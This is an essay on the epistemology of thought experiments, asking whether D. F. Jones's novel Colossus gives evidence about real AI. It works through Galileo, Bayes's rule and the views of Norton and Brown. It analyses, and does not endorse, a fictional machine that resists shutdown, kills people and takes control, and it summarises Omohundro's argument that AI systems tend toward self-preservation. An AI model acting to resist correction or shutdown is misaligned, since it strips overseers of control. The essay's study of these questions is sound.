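# Whether a Novel About Rogue AI Can Be Evidence: Theories of Thought Experiments Applied to Fiction

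## How an imagined case could teach anything, and the novel used as a test

A thought experiment is an imagined case that someone thinks through to reach a conclusion. Physicists, economists and historians use them, and philosophers rely on them heavily. Many read like very short stories, which raises the question of whether a long story could do the same job. This report considers novels about rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and resists correction. Readers may finish such a novel more worried about real machines than before, and the question is whether the book gives them any reason to be.

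Thought experiments are uncontroversial when they illustrate a difficult idea or help to teach one, but not when people use them to find out what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes the usual pattern, in which someone imagines a situation, lets it run or intervenes in it, sees what happens and draws a conclusion. A laboratory experiment follows the same pattern, but its result comes from nature, while in a thought experiment the person who set up the case also supplies the result. The London School of Economics course-notes chapter *Thought Experiments* uses the term "Epistemological Problem" for the question of where any new information about the world could then come from. The problem is hardest for empiricists, who hold that all knowledge of the world ultimately comes from experience.

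Sometimes it is easy to see how an imagined case can teach us something. One example in the same notes is whether a passenger in a falling lift should jump just before it lands. The lift is travelling at about 200 kilometres an hour, and a jump would reduce that by 10 at most, so it would hardly help. We can learn this without dropping a lift because it follows, by subtraction, from what people already know about how fast lifts fall and how fast people can jump. Galileo's argument about falling bodies is more puzzling because it seems to contain no measurements.

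### Galileo's falling bodies

Aristotle held that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weights, so that a stone ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast. Galileo attacked the idea in *Two New Sciences* (1638), a dialogue in which Salviati speaks for Galileo, Simplicio defends Aristotle and Sagredo listens with an open mind. The passage, as Fowler reproduces it in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*, begins with a real test. Sagredo has dropped a cannon ball of a hundred pounds or more and a musket ball of half a pound from a height of 200 cubits, and the cannon ball did not win by so much as a span. Salviati answers that the point can be proved "even without further experiment". His proof goes like this:

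1. Every falling body has a natural speed of its own, which changes only if something drives the body on or holds it back.
2. Suppose that heavier bodies fall faster. Let a large stone fall with a speed of eight and a small stone with a speed of four.
3. Tie the stones together. The small one holds back the large one and the large one hurries the small one along, so the pair falls more slowly than eight.
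4. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone. By the supposition in step 2, it falls faster than eight.
5. Nothing can fall both more slowly and faster than eight, so the supposition is false.

Simplicio is "all at sea" because it seems to him that the small stone must add its weight to the large one. Salviati replies that it does so only at rest. A handful of hemp laid on a stone in a balance makes the stone weigh more, but hemp tied to a falling stone does not press down on it. We feel a load on our shoulders when we stop it from moving, and would feel nothing if we were falling as fast as the load. Salviati compares this to trying to strike a man with a lance while he runs away as fast as you chase him.

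Salviati's reply contains no new observation, but it draws on old ones, since anyone who has carried a sack knows what he means about shoulders. Having no new data therefore doesn't mean having no data, and much of the later argument among philosophers is about how much people can learn from old data by thinking.

The five steps also don't establish Galileo's further conclusion, that large and small bodies fall at the same speed. They leave open the odd possibility that heavier bodies fall more slowly, which a mirror image of the argument rules out. If the heavy stone has a speed of four and the light one a speed of eight, the two tied together should fall at a speed in between, but the pair is heavier than either stone and so should fall more slowly than four. Weight therefore makes no difference in either direction. To conclude that all bodies fall alike, we must also know that nothing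 else makes a difference, and tying stones together can't establish that. Galileo himself limits the conclusion to bodies "of the same specific gravity" (density), and Sagredo remarks that no one would expect cork to fall through air as fast as lead. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies*, notes that the philosopher Simon Blackburn credits Galileo with refuting Aristotle but not with proving his own law. That seems the safer reading, because the refutation depends very little on experience and the law depends on it more.

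Even so, a refutation reached without an experiment is remarkable. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that imagined cases, much like laboratory work, can both show people that nature does not fit their expectations and suggest how those expectations should change.

Thought experiments can also fail while feeling just as convincing as those that succeed. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined someone throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there was no edge there. If it bounces back, something beyond the supposed edge stopped it, and that thing takes up space too. Lucretius concluded that space has no edge and must therefore be infinite. For centuries the argument had no obvious flaw. But a circle has no end and still has a finite length, and the universe might be a three-dimensional counterpart of a circle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points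 out. Lucretius could not picture a finite space without an edge, so he wrongly assumed that none could exist. Any account of how thought experiments teach has to allow for failures like this.

### Evidential force and Bayes's rule

Evidential force is how much something should change a reasonable person's confidence in a claim. It differs from persuasive power, which is how much that thing actually changes people's confidence. A frightening story may persuade many readers and still have very little evidential force.

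Bayes's rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, makes the idea exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

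The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

Suppose an inspector is checking a gas valve of a make in which one valve in twenty is faulty. Before any test, the odds of a fault are 1 to 19. Under a pressure test, the gauge drops for 80 per cent of faulty valves and 4 per cent of sound ones. If the gauge drops, the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20, and the odds of a fault rise to 20 to 19, a probability of a little over 51 per cent. If the gauge holds steady, the ratio is 20 divided by 96, or about 0.21, and the odds fall to roughly 1 to 91. Although the test is strong, a drop in the gauge makes a fault only about as likely as not, because faults are rare in this make.

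Now suppose that the valve has a blue handle, and that half of the faulty valves and half of the sound ones have blue handles. The likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying the odds of a fault by 1 leaves them unchanged. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 has no evidential force for the claim in question, however striking it is, though it may have plenty for another claim. If only one factory fits blue handles, the handle is excellent evidence of where the valve was made. So it makes little sense to ask how strong a piece of evidence is without saying what it is evidence for.

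The rule is also awkward to apply to thought experiments, because it needs an observation and Galileo only imagined his two stones falling. A perfect reasoner would have noticed the contradiction in Aristotle's view from the start and given that view no credence. Real people have not worked out everything that follows from their beliefs, so they can learn something from discovering a contradiction, although in an unusual way. A novel provides at least one ordinary observation, that a writer wrote this story with this ending. The likelihood ratio then depends on whether the writer would have been less likely to do so if the claim were false. That ratio has to be calculated separately, and it will depend on the claim.

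### *Colossus*

The test case is *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British author D. F. Jones. Many people know Joseph Sargent's 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, better, but what follows is about the book. Philosophers dispute whether a novel can be a thought experiment, but for now it is enough that *Colossus* resembles one in form. Jones sets up a situation, shows how it develops, and leaves the reader with a strong sense of having learned how such a situation would unfold.

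Charles Forbin has led the construction of Colossus for twelve years. It is a computer sealed inside the Rocky Mountains that controls the nuclear missiles of the United States of North America. The President has it activated and tells the world that a machine is now in charge of defence. Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks for a direct link to it, which both governments allow. The machines begin to trade scientific theories beyond human knowledge, too fast for anyone to monitor, and the two leaders cut the link because they fear for their military secrets. When the leaders refuse the machines' demand to restore it, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither machine will shoot the missiles down until the link is working again. The leaders give in, but the explosions still kill thousands. Forbin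 and his Soviet counterpart then plan to disable the warheads gradually during routine maintenance. The machines have the Soviet scientist executed, and Colossus announces that it has taken control of the world. It detects the sabotage, sets off a tampered warhead in its silo and destroys Los Angeles as a punishment. Dellinger (2019) recounts the last scene in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*. Colossus predicts that Forbin will come "to respect and love" it, and Forbin insists that he never will.

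Much of this outcome is already in place before anyone turns the machine on. In the opening chapter, available on the bookselling site BingeBooks, Forbin goes to the White House to report that Colossus is ready, and tries to talk the President into second thoughts. He brings up an insecticide that caused a plague of red mites by killing the insects that ate them. The President says that they beat the plague. Forbin agrees, and adds that the insecticide was withdrawn, but "this time there is no way of walking back". The project is meant to be unstoppable, because the deterrent is credible only if no frightened or corrupt official can interfere with it. Kirkus Reviews (1967) picked out the phrase that sums up the design, "no human being can touch Colossus". Forbin's team even left the final safety check to Colossus, which inspected itself for three days and nights, because experts had concluded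 that it would do the job better than they could.

Forbin argues from a past case, the insecticide, to a new one, Colossus, much as a reader might want to argue from the novel to real AI. For Forbin the plague of mites is a fact. He remembers the abandoned townships and the imported eggs, and this gives him some reason to expect side effects from Colossus. The reader has only Jones's invention of the plague. If the passage persuades a reader who knows that real pesticides have sometimes worked this way, the evidence is that knowledge, which came from farming and entomology.

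### Three claims a reader might take away

People who say that *Colossus* taught them something about AI could be making very different claims. The possibility claim is that a machine built to keep the peace could turn on its builders. The conditional claim is that a machine with one overriding aim and the means to resist would stop people from disconnecting it. The likelihood claim is that real AI systems will probably behave this way. People can easily slide from one claim to another in conversation, but evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

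A single case is enough to establish a possibility claim. If the story is coherent, it is a counterexample to the view that a peacekeeping machine could not conceivably turn on its builders. But "could" has stronger and weaker senses. A coherent story may show that something involves no contradiction without showing that the laws of physics allow it or that any engineer could build it. Readers are also poor judges of whether a story is coherent, as Lucretius's spear illustrates.

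The conditional claim is much harder to support, because it covers what would happen, or at least usually happen, whenever the conditions hold. One story in which a machine resists cannot establish that. Another novelist could give a machine the same mission and missiles and have it accept disconnection, perhaps because its mission is to carry out the government's wishes and the government now wants it off. The two stories would be equally possible but would suggest opposite conclusions. To support the conditional claim, *Colossus* would have to give a reason why the aim and the means lead to resistance, and that reason would have to hold outside the book. One candidate is that a disconnected machine can no longer keep the peace, so a machine with no other aim has a motive to stay connected. But a reader could accept or reject that reasoning without knowing the novel, and it is an open question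 how much the story adds to it.

The likelihood claim needs something else again, namely information about how often the conditions hold. Write A for "this AI system has one overriding aim and the means to resist" and B for "this AI system stops people disconnecting it". Then

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

The conditional claim concerns only P(B given A). If a reader is convinced that this is 90 per cent, and 2 per cent of real systems satisfy A, that route contributes 1.8 percentage points to the probability of resistance. If 80 per cent of systems satisfy A, it contributes 72 percentage points. *Colossus* provides no evidence about whether the true share is closer to 2 or 80 per cent, because Jones gave his machine the aim and the missiles. The last term matters too, because systems with many modest aims might resist disconnection for reasons that never occurred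 to Jones. The likelihood claim could then be true even if the novel did little to show it.

Philosophers disagree sharply about how thought experiments work. An account on which *Colossus* supports the possibility claim well may give the novel no bearing on the likelihood claim. We can test each account by asking what it allows the novel to show about all three claims.

A story can also provide things other than evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts thought experiments by whether their purpose is to count for or against a theory, to help people discover one, or to help people understand something abstract. A novel might do well at discovery or understanding without providing any evidence.

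Discovery is the easier of the two to confuse with evidence. A reader of *Colossus* may never have considered that two rival defence computers might side with each other rather than with the governments they serve. After reading the novel, they give the idea some probability, where before they gave it none because they had not thought of it. The novel has only added a hypothesis to the reader's list, though the change feels like being persuaded. How probable the reader should consider that hypothesis depends on what else they know about computers.

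A novel can improve a reader's understanding without changing their confidence in any claim. Someone may already be quite sure that it is unwise to hand nuclear weapons to a machine no one can switch off, and be no surer after reading the book. The White House scene can still help them understand why a sensible person would do it anyway. The President is worn down by responsibility for millions of lives. The fact that no one can switch the machine off relieves him of that responsibility, and it also removes any remedy if the machine goes wrong. A reader who sees this connection has gained something, even if they give all three claims the same odds as before.

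## Norton: thought experiments are arguments in disguise

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks that whatever a thought experiment teaches about the world comes from what the thinker already knew, since an imagined case contains no new observations. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, he describes thought experiments as ordinary arguments "disguised in a vivid pictorial or narrative form". On this view, the falling stones make Galileo's argument easier to follow and remember, but no stronger. Norton holds that thinking can rearrange what people know and draw out its consequences, but cannot produce new knowledge of the world.

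Norton makes two claims, and a person could accept one without the other. The first, about justification, is that a thought experiment justifies its conclusion only as far as the argument that can be reconstructed from it does. The second, about psychology, is that performing a thought experiment is carrying out an argument, even if the thinker skips steps and leaves premises unspoken. Norton concedes that the second claim is partly for psychologists to test, and that the first alone tightly limits what we can learn from thought experiments. He defends both because he thinks the match between thought experiments and arguments would otherwise be a strange coincidence. Similarly, if a clairvoyant's revelations about our schooldays never went beyond what is in the school yearbook, we would suspect the clairvoyant of having read it.

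The claim about justification leads to what Norton calls the elimination thesis, that a plain argument could replace any thought experiment and prove just as much, although it might be harder to follow. If the thesis holds for fiction, an argument that fits on a page could prove everything *Colossus* can. Norton writes about thought experiments in science and says only that he expects his analysis to work elsewhere, so applying it to a novel goes beyond what he defends in detail.

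Norton uses "argument" broadly. It covers deductive arguments, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, and inductive ones, in which they only make it probable. It also covers informal reasoning with unstated premises.

### The rotating disk

Norton's model reconstruction is of a thought experiment that helped Einstein towards the general theory of relativity in 1912. Einstein imagined someone measuring a spinning disk by laying short rods across it and around its rim. According to special relativity, a moving object shrinks along its direction of motion but not across it. Norton's version of the argument runs roughly as follows:

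1. In Euclidean geometry, the kind taught in school, a circle's circumference is π times its diameter.
2. The geometry of a disk at rest is Euclidean.
3. On a spinning disk, rods laid along a radius move at right angles to their own length, so they do not shrink.
4. Rods laid along the rim move in the direction of their own length, so they do shrink.
5. More rods therefore fit around the rim, and the measured circumference is more than π times the diameter. (From 2, 3 and 4)
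6. The geometry of a spinning disk is therefore not Euclidean. (From 1 and 5)

If 100 rods span the diameter, about 314 fit around the rim when the disk is at rest. When the rim moves at 60 per cent of the speed of light, each rod on it shrinks to 80 per cent of its length, and about 393 fit.

Steps 3 and 4 of this argument depend on experience because they rest on special relativity, which is supported by experiments. In other cases, experience enters unnoticed as tacit knowledge, which a person has learned from experience but never put into words. Norton's example is our confidence that space never runs out. Nobody has ever met a boundary with nothing behind it, and Lucretius relies on that experience in his spear thought experiment without mentioning it.

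One thought experiment that nobody could reconstruct as an argument would refute the claim about justification. Norton says he has not found one in science, even among the cases critics offer as counterexamples.

### Conflicting pairs

Norton tests every theory of thought experiments, including his own, with conflicting pairs, which are two thought experiments that support opposite conclusions. The theory must explain why at least one of the pair fails, and other evidence that its conclusion is false is not enough. Scientists accept the same duty in the laboratory. When D. C. Miller reported in 1921 that he had detected the earth's motion through the ether, the medium once supposed to carry light, Einstein suggested that tiny temperature differences in the equipment had produced the result, rather than only replying that relativity ruled it out.

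The rotating disk belongs to a pair of thought experiments with conflicting results. In a 1919 letter to Einstein, Joseph Petzold proposed treating the disk as a nest of thin rings. Each ring moves along its own length and so contracts, while the diameter stays the same, making the circumference less than π times the diameter. Norton finds that Petzold's version rests on a false premise. It assumes that a rigid ring could start spinning and stay rigid, but the contraction would shatter it.

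Lucretius's spear thought experiment also has a counterpart with the opposite conclusion. Aristotle argued that the universe cannot be infinite, and Norton retells the argument with an endless pointer that turns about a centre and an endless straight line off to one side. The pointer starts out parallel to the line. Once it has turned at all, it crosses the line somewhere, perhaps very far away. But there is no first angle at which it crosses, because it had already crossed at 10 degrees before it reached 20, and at 5 before it reached 10. Aristotle concluded that the pointer never crosses, which is absurd. That last step is mistaken, because the lack of a first angle doesn't rule out a crossing, just as the lack of a smallest positive fraction doesn't rule out positive fractions. Lucretius's argument fails too, because it relies on the false premise that a space without an edge must be infinite.

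Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, gives an example in which the story draws attention to the wrong premise. Someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot of exactly the same size. In space, the rod drifts towards the slot at an angle while staying parallel to it. Seen from the plate, the moving rod has shrunk, so it passes through. Seen from the rod, the slot is moving and has shrunk, so the rod should not fit through. Norton writes out the premises and finds that the false one is that the two views are mirror images of each other, not that moving objects really shrink, which the story leads readers to doubt. A rod and slot that are parallel in one view are tilted in the other, and the tilt lets the longer rod through the shorter slot.

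A reader of *Colossus* could make a similar mistake by blaming the disaster on the machine's superhuman intelligence, because that is the most striking thing in the book. The disaster may instead depend on a mundane assumption about how the engineers built the machine.

### The mark of success

Norton also has an argument that does not depend on empiricism. Thought experiments often go wrong, so we cannot trust them on their track record, as we might trust an oracle that was usually right. Defenders of nearly every scientific theory, including some very bad ones, have found thought experiments that support it. People still rely on some thought experiments, and Norton thinks this is reasonable only if something distinguishes the good ones from the bad.

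The mark must be a structure that stays fixed while the details of a thought experiment vary. It cannot be the author's reputation, because people pass thought experiments around as text and judge them by working through them. It cannot be the whole text either, because some details make no difference to the argument. Newton used a spinning bucket of water to argue that space is absolute, and his argument is the same whether the bucket is wooden or leather. Norton counts any system of such structures as a logic. He expects the familiar logics to be enough, because logicians have had centuries to write down any new pattern of reasoning that scientists found useful.

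This makes the thesis hard to refute, perhaps too hard. Stuart (2020), in *The material theory of induction and the epistemology of thought experiments*, points out that if an argument is anything a present or future logic can classify, then every inference is an argument by definition. The objection seems fair against the bare claim that thought experiments are arguments, but it has less force against Norton's practice of writing out the premises and looking for the false one, which can show that a particular thought experiment fails.

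Other philosophers credit thought experiments with some extra power that arguments lack. Norton has four standard replies:

- **Denial:** thought experiments do not have the power.
- **Incorporation:** arguments can have it too.
- **Irrelevance:** the power is real but does nothing to justify the conclusion.
- **Unreliability:** nobody could tell when the power was working properly.

Norton uses the irrelevant details in thought experiments to argue against the idea that we learn by watching events in the mind's eye. He imagines an electric motor that turns a generator, which in turn powers the motor, while a shiny brass meter shows electricity to spare. The picture is clear, but the machine would violate the conservation of energy. Galileo's argument about falling bodies would have been the same if he had imagined a brick and a pebble.

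Norton uses incorporation to answer psychologists' work on mental models, the inner representations that people manipulate to see what would follow. Someone who hears that the fork is to the left of the plate and the knife is to the right of it can picture the table and see that the fork is to the left of the knife. Norton answers that the picture works because it fits a template that holds for any three objects in a row, and that a set of reliable templates is a logic. He gives the same reply to Tamar Gendler's objection that arguments cannot reorganise a person's concepts as thought experiments do. James Robert Brown thinks that some thought experiments give direct insight into laws of nature. Norton's main objection is that such insight is unreliable, because two people with opposite insights could not find out which of them was mistaken.

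### Two objections

Stuart thinks that imagining the scenario sometimes supplies a premise that the written argument takes for granted. His example is from Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity. The same current flows in a conductor whether the conductor moves past a magnet at rest or the magnet moves past the conductor at rest. The electrical theory of the time explained the two cases differently because, in that theory, rest was absolute and an electric field arose only when the magnet moved. Einstein concluded that physics should do without absolute rest. Norton's reconstruction starts from the premise that the theory distinguishes between two cases that no observation can tell apart. Stuart says that performing the thought experiment is what justifies this premise, and that the rest of the argument only extends it.

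Norton had already answered a similar suggestion from Gendler. Imagining a case may call up tacit knowledge, but the thinker must still get from that knowledge to a result, and Norton asks what ensures that the result is true if they don't reach it by reasoning. The magnet is also a weak example for Stuart, since physicists had known from laboratory work since the 1830s that moving either the magnet or the conductor produces a current. Stuart's point is more convincing as an account of how people notice premises. Someone may never have asked what would make a machine accept being switched off until they read about one that doesn't. They have then found a premise worth checking, but they can't check it by reading the novel.

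Bishop (1999), in *Why Thought Experiments Are Not Arguments*, objects that one thought experiment can correspond to two arguments. Einstein imagined a box of light with a shutter that a clock opens at a known moment to release one particle of light. Weighing the box before and after would show how much energy had left, so an observer could know both the time and the energy more exactly than quantum theory allows. Niels Bohr reached the opposite conclusion from the same box. He argued that weighing the box moves it slightly in the earth's gravity, which by Einstein's own theory changes the clock's rate enough to restore the limit. Since Einstein and Bohr gave different arguments about the same thought experiment, Bishop concludes that the thought experiment cannot be identical with the arguments.

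Norton replies that Einstein and Bohr performed two similar thought experiments, Bohr's in a world where gravity affects clocks and Einstein's in a world where it does not. Anyone who ignores this difference when counting thought experiments should also ignore it when counting arguments. The reply works, but it makes it harder to say what *Colossus* shows, because two people can read the same pages and perform different thought experiments, one about intelligent machines and the other about nuclear deterrence. On Norton's view, neither reader has a definite conclusion to defend until they have written down their premises.

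### *Colossus* as a numbered argument

Here is a reconstruction for readers who take the book to be about machines:

1. The machine has one overriding aim, and it does whatever it expects to serve that aim best.
2. It foresees that people may disconnect it.
3. Disconnection would defeat the aim.
4. It has no further aim of staying correctable, that is, of letting people stop or change it.
5. It has the means to resist, at less cost to its aim than disconnection would bring.
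6. Therefore it will stop people from disconnecting it. (From 1 to 5)

The conclusion follows closely from the premises. The argument leaves out the mountain, the insecticide, Guardian and Forbin, and on Norton's view it is no weaker without them.

Jones stipulates most of the premises. He gives Colossus its mission, enough intelligence to notice sabotage disguised as routine maintenance, and the missiles and sealed mountain that let it resist. He establishes premise 4 by omission, since nobody in the story gives Colossus a wish to remain correctable. Premise 3 is different because a disconnected machine cannot do anything, whatever the author decides. But it still depends partly on the plot, because disconnecting Colossus would not defeat its aim if another machine would carry on the work just as well.

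An argument of this kind can reasonably stipulate its premises, because it shows what follows if they hold, even if they never do. Readers make a mistake when they remember the conclusion but forget that it depends on those premises.

The argument about deterrence in the novel's White House scene does give a reason for a premise. A reader who already believes that governments want credible deterrents, and that officials can be frightened or corrupt, has some reason to think a real government might build a machine that people cannot easily switch off. As with the insecticide, Norton would say that all the support comes from what the reader already knew.

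The argument also exists without a story, as the elimination thesis would lead us to expect. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made much the same case in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that advanced AI systems of many designs would tend to protect themselves unless their designers explicitly prevented it, because a system that no longer exists cannot pursue its goals. His example is a robot that cares only about playing chess. It has a reason to avoid destruction because, once destroyed, it would never play chess again. Omohundro's condition about designers serves the same purpose as premise 4, and his argument does not require the machine to have a grand mission.

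### "The Evitable Conflict"

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) looks like the other half of a conflicting pair. Four great computers, the Machines, run the world's economy. Like all of Asimov's robots, they must not harm people or allow them to come to harm, and they must obey orders except where obedience would cause harm. Stephen Byerley, the world's chief administrator, worries about small failures, such as a steel surplus and a delayed canal, and suspects sabotage by a movement that opposes the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing the failures themselves to ease their opponents out of positions of influence, because they have reasoned that humanity would suffer without them. Nobody dies, and Calvin thinks the result may be wonderful.

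The conditional claim holds in both stories, because in each a machine with one overriding aim protects itself from people who would remove it. The stories differ on whether people come to harm under such a machine. Colossus destroys Los Angeles to make a point, while the Machines only cause a few people to lose their jobs. This difference comes from the overriding aim in premise 1. Colossus can sacrifice a city for peace, but the Machines' aim counts harm to people as failure. If we state the machine's aim in each argument, the conflict disappears, since both could be right about the machines they describe. Which aims real machines will have is a factual question that neither author was in a position to answer.

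Asimov's story also shows that premise 4 needs tightening. The Machines aim to obey people, but another aim outranks that one. A wish to remain correctable protects people only if the machine never finds a good enough reason to set it aside. A story conflicts with *Colossus* on the conditional claim itself only if premise 4 is false in that story. Premise 4 is false for the obedient machine in the previous section, whose mission is to carry out the government's wishes.

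### From the premises to a probability

The likelihood claim requires the premises to be true of real systems. To estimate how probable this is for a system that a company plans to build, someone can estimate the probability of each premise, assuming that the ones before it hold, and multiply these probabilities. The figures below are invented to show the method.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
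|---|---|---|
| 1. One overriding aim | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2. Foresees disconnection | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 3. Disconnection would defeat the aim | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 4. No further aim of staying correctable | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 5. Means to resist | 0.4 | 0.15 |

Each premise in the table is at least 40 per cent likely, and three are at least 90 per cent likely, but the probability that they all hold is about 15 per cent. Each probability must be estimated assuming the earlier premises hold, because the premises may be connected. For instance, a company that gives a system dangerous powers may also try harder to keep it correctable. The 15 per cent figure covers only this route to resistance.

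The result depends heavily on the last two figures. If they were 0.9 and 0.8, the total would be about 55 per cent. If both were 0.1, it would be under 1 per cent. *Colossus* cannot help anyone choose between these estimates, because all five premises hold in the story only because Jones decided they would. The figures would have to come from people who know how companies build and use AI systems, and from tests of the systems themselves.

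### Facts about machines

Stuart argues that Norton's theory of thought experiments does not fit well with his theory of induction. Chemists who find that one pure sample of bismuth melts at 271 degrees Celsius can safely conclude that other pure samples will too, but someone who finds that a piece of wax melts at 91 degrees cannot conclude the same about all wax. The two inferences have the same form, from one sample to all. According to Norton, the first is good because of a fact about chemistry, that pure samples of an element generally share a melting point, and there is no such fact about wax.

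This is a problem for the idea that readers can recognise a good thought experiment from the structure of its text. If facts about the subject justify an inductive step, the structure cannot show whether the step is good. Stuart (2016), in *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments*, had already argued that by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never justifies a thought experiment in any deep sense. In the later paper he suggests a compromise. Norton could keep his original account for deductive thought experiments. For inductive ones, he should reconstruct only the step that goes beyond the imagined case, look for the fact that would justify it, and give up both the elimination thesis and the claim about psychology. This seems sensible and keeps the part of Norton's view that matters most for judging a novel.

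The inductive step in *Colossus* goes from this machine to machines in general. It relies on the easily missed assumption that Colossus is typical. Norton warns that storytelling conventions give thought experimenters great freedom to decide what is typical and what they can ignore. He blames the misuse of that freedom in one thought experiment for decades of confused science. A novelist has far more freedom than a physicist and no duty to depict typical cases.

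Evidence from real AI systems therefore has to settle whether they are more like bismuth or more like wax. If their behaviour depends mostly on design details that vary between systems, a single machine, even a real one, is a poor guide to the others. If nearly everything that pursues a goal competently also protects itself, as Omohundro argued, that regularity could justify generalising from one machine to others, as the uniformity of chemical elements does for samples of bismuth.

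The same requirement applies to a reader who says only that real AI resembles Colossus. In 1871 the physicist George Stoney suggested that hydrogen gives off light at a few fixed frequencies for much the same reason that a violin string produces a fixed set of notes. The resemblance was real, but the frequencies turned out to have a quantum mechanical explanation unrelated to vibrating strings. Norton (*Author's responses*, 2020) says that such an analogy has no warrant because the underlying similarity it relies on does not exist. He also holds that anyone who uses probabilities must show that the facts of the case justify using them. The 15 per cent in the table would fail that test until someone had reasons for the figures behind it.

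*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (Peden 2021) discusses a challenge to this theory from Richard Dawid, who describes inductions that seem reasonable even though no local fact appears to support them. But Dawid's cases come from an unusual thought experiment in physics. Inferences about machines look much more like the ordinary ones about bismuth and wax, where background facts plainly matter.

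### Norton's verdict on the three claims

Norton has not written about *Colossus*, but his view gives a fairly clear answer on each claim. The novel supports the possibility claim in its weakest sense, that such a machine is conceivable. Even that argument relies on the premise that the story is coherent. Readers have to check this premise, and the rod and the slot show how easily a hidden assumption can mislead them. An argument that engineers could actually build the machine would need premises from computer science.

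The conditional claim is close to certain when it includes all five premises, but readers usually state only premises 1 and 5, the overriding aim and the means to resist. That version is too strong, because a machine could meet both conditions and still accept disconnection if its aim included staying correctable. On the invented figures, and assuming that the premises are independent, a machine that meets those two conditions has about a 43 per cent chance of meeting the other three. A reader who first met the reasoning in *Colossus* has good reason to believe it, but no better reason than someone who learned it from Omohundro's chess robot.

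On Norton's account, the novel is no evidence for the likelihood claim. An argument for that claim needs premises about how people build real machines, and nothing Jones made up can serve as one.

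## Brown: some thought experiments give direct insight into laws of nature

If Norton is right, an argument on a single page could establish anything a reader can learn from *Colossus*. James Robert Brown, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks that a few thought experiments do more. He argues that they let us grasp a law of nature directly, by something like perception, without using our senses or inferring the law from what we already know. If a novel could do that too, restating it as an argument would leave out the most valuable thing in it.

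Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, compares thought experiments with laboratory work. However much calculation a laboratory experiment involves, the experimenter has to look at something at some point, such as a thermometer or a piece of litmus paper. Norton thinks a thought experiment has no such moment and only moves from some statements to others, while Brown thinks the best ones do have it. They agree that we "see" the stones fall in our imagination, but Brown adds that we also see, with the mind's eye, the law they obey.

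Brown does not think that Norton's success at rewriting thought experiments as arguments settles the matter. We judge which of two people is bigger by looking at their shapes. Even if the bigger person always turned out to contain more molecules, it would not follow that we had been counting molecules. This is a fair objection to Norton's claim about psychology, but a weaker one to his claim about justification, because we can use an argument to judge whether to believe a conclusion even if nobody had that argument in mind.

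### Destructive, constructive and Platonic

Brown sorts thought experiments by what they do to theories. Destructive ones count against a theory. They can do this by drawing out a contradiction in it, as the first half of Galileo's case does, or by showing that it conflicts with something else we firmly believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Erwin Schrödinger's cat as an example of the second kind. The cat is shut in a chamber with a flask of poison that breaks if a radioactive atom decays. On one interpretation of quantum theory, the cat is a blend of living and dead after an hour, which conflicts with what everyone believes about cats even though the theory doesn't contradict itself.

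Constructive thought experiments support a theory. Simon Stevin imagined a chain draped over the two slopes of a frictionless wedge and asked whether it would slide. The answer is hard to see until we add links underneath to join the ends into a loop. The loop can't start turning by itself, because it would then turn forever. The added links pull equally on both sides, so the original chain must stay at rest without them.

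Platonic thought experiments, in Brown's sense, destroy one theory and establish another. His main example is Galileo's. Once we see that a large stone tied to a small one can't fall both faster and slower than the large stone alone, he thinks it is "perfectly obvious" that everything falls at the same speed. Grundmann (2015), in *Platonism and the A Priori in Thought Experiments*, mentions Darrell Rowbottom's objection that whether a thought experiment belongs to this class depends on an accident of history. If nobody had held Aristotle's view, Galileo's case would have had no theory to destroy, but whatever insight it gives would have been the same. Whether a thought experiment counts as Platonic therefore matters less than whether it succeeds in establishing a theory.

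### From falling stones to abstract laws

Brown's case for a priori knowledge of nature rests on four claims about Galileo:

1. The thought experiment gives us knowledge of how bodies fall.
2. It uses no new observations.
3. We do not derive the conclusion from old observations.
4. The conclusion is not a truth of logic.

If all four are true, we know something about nature that we did not learn from experience or logic. Brown does not claim such knowledge is certain. Mathematicians have believed many false "theorems", and he thinks the mind's eye can make mistakes just as ordinary eyes can.

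He defends the fourth claim by imagining a world in which red things fall faster than blue ones. Galileo's reasoning would fail there, because tying two red things together does not make a redder thing. It works for weight because weights add up, so two 50-kilogram bodies make one 100-kilogram body. Physicists call such properties extensive. Colour and temperature are intensive, so two bodies at 50 degrees do not make one at 100. Brown points out that the same reasoning would refute a theory like Aristotle's for any extensive property, including height and volume. He takes this as further evidence of a priori insight, because the general result goes far beyond anything we have experienced.

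Brown then has to explain how anyone could have such an insight, and he begins with what a law of nature is. For David Hume, a law was a regularity that we have noticed and come to expect. But some regularities are accidents. Every book that ever enters Bob's office might be in English without any law against French ones. Brown prefers a view that David Armstrong, Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley developed independently, on which a law is a link between properties. If it is a law that Fs are Gs, being F necessitates being G, which Armstrong writes as N(F,G). The link guarantees that all Fs are Gs, but all Fs could be Gs without it. In Tooley's version, these properties are abstract entities outside space and time. The link is also contingent, so in another possible world being F might necessitate something else.

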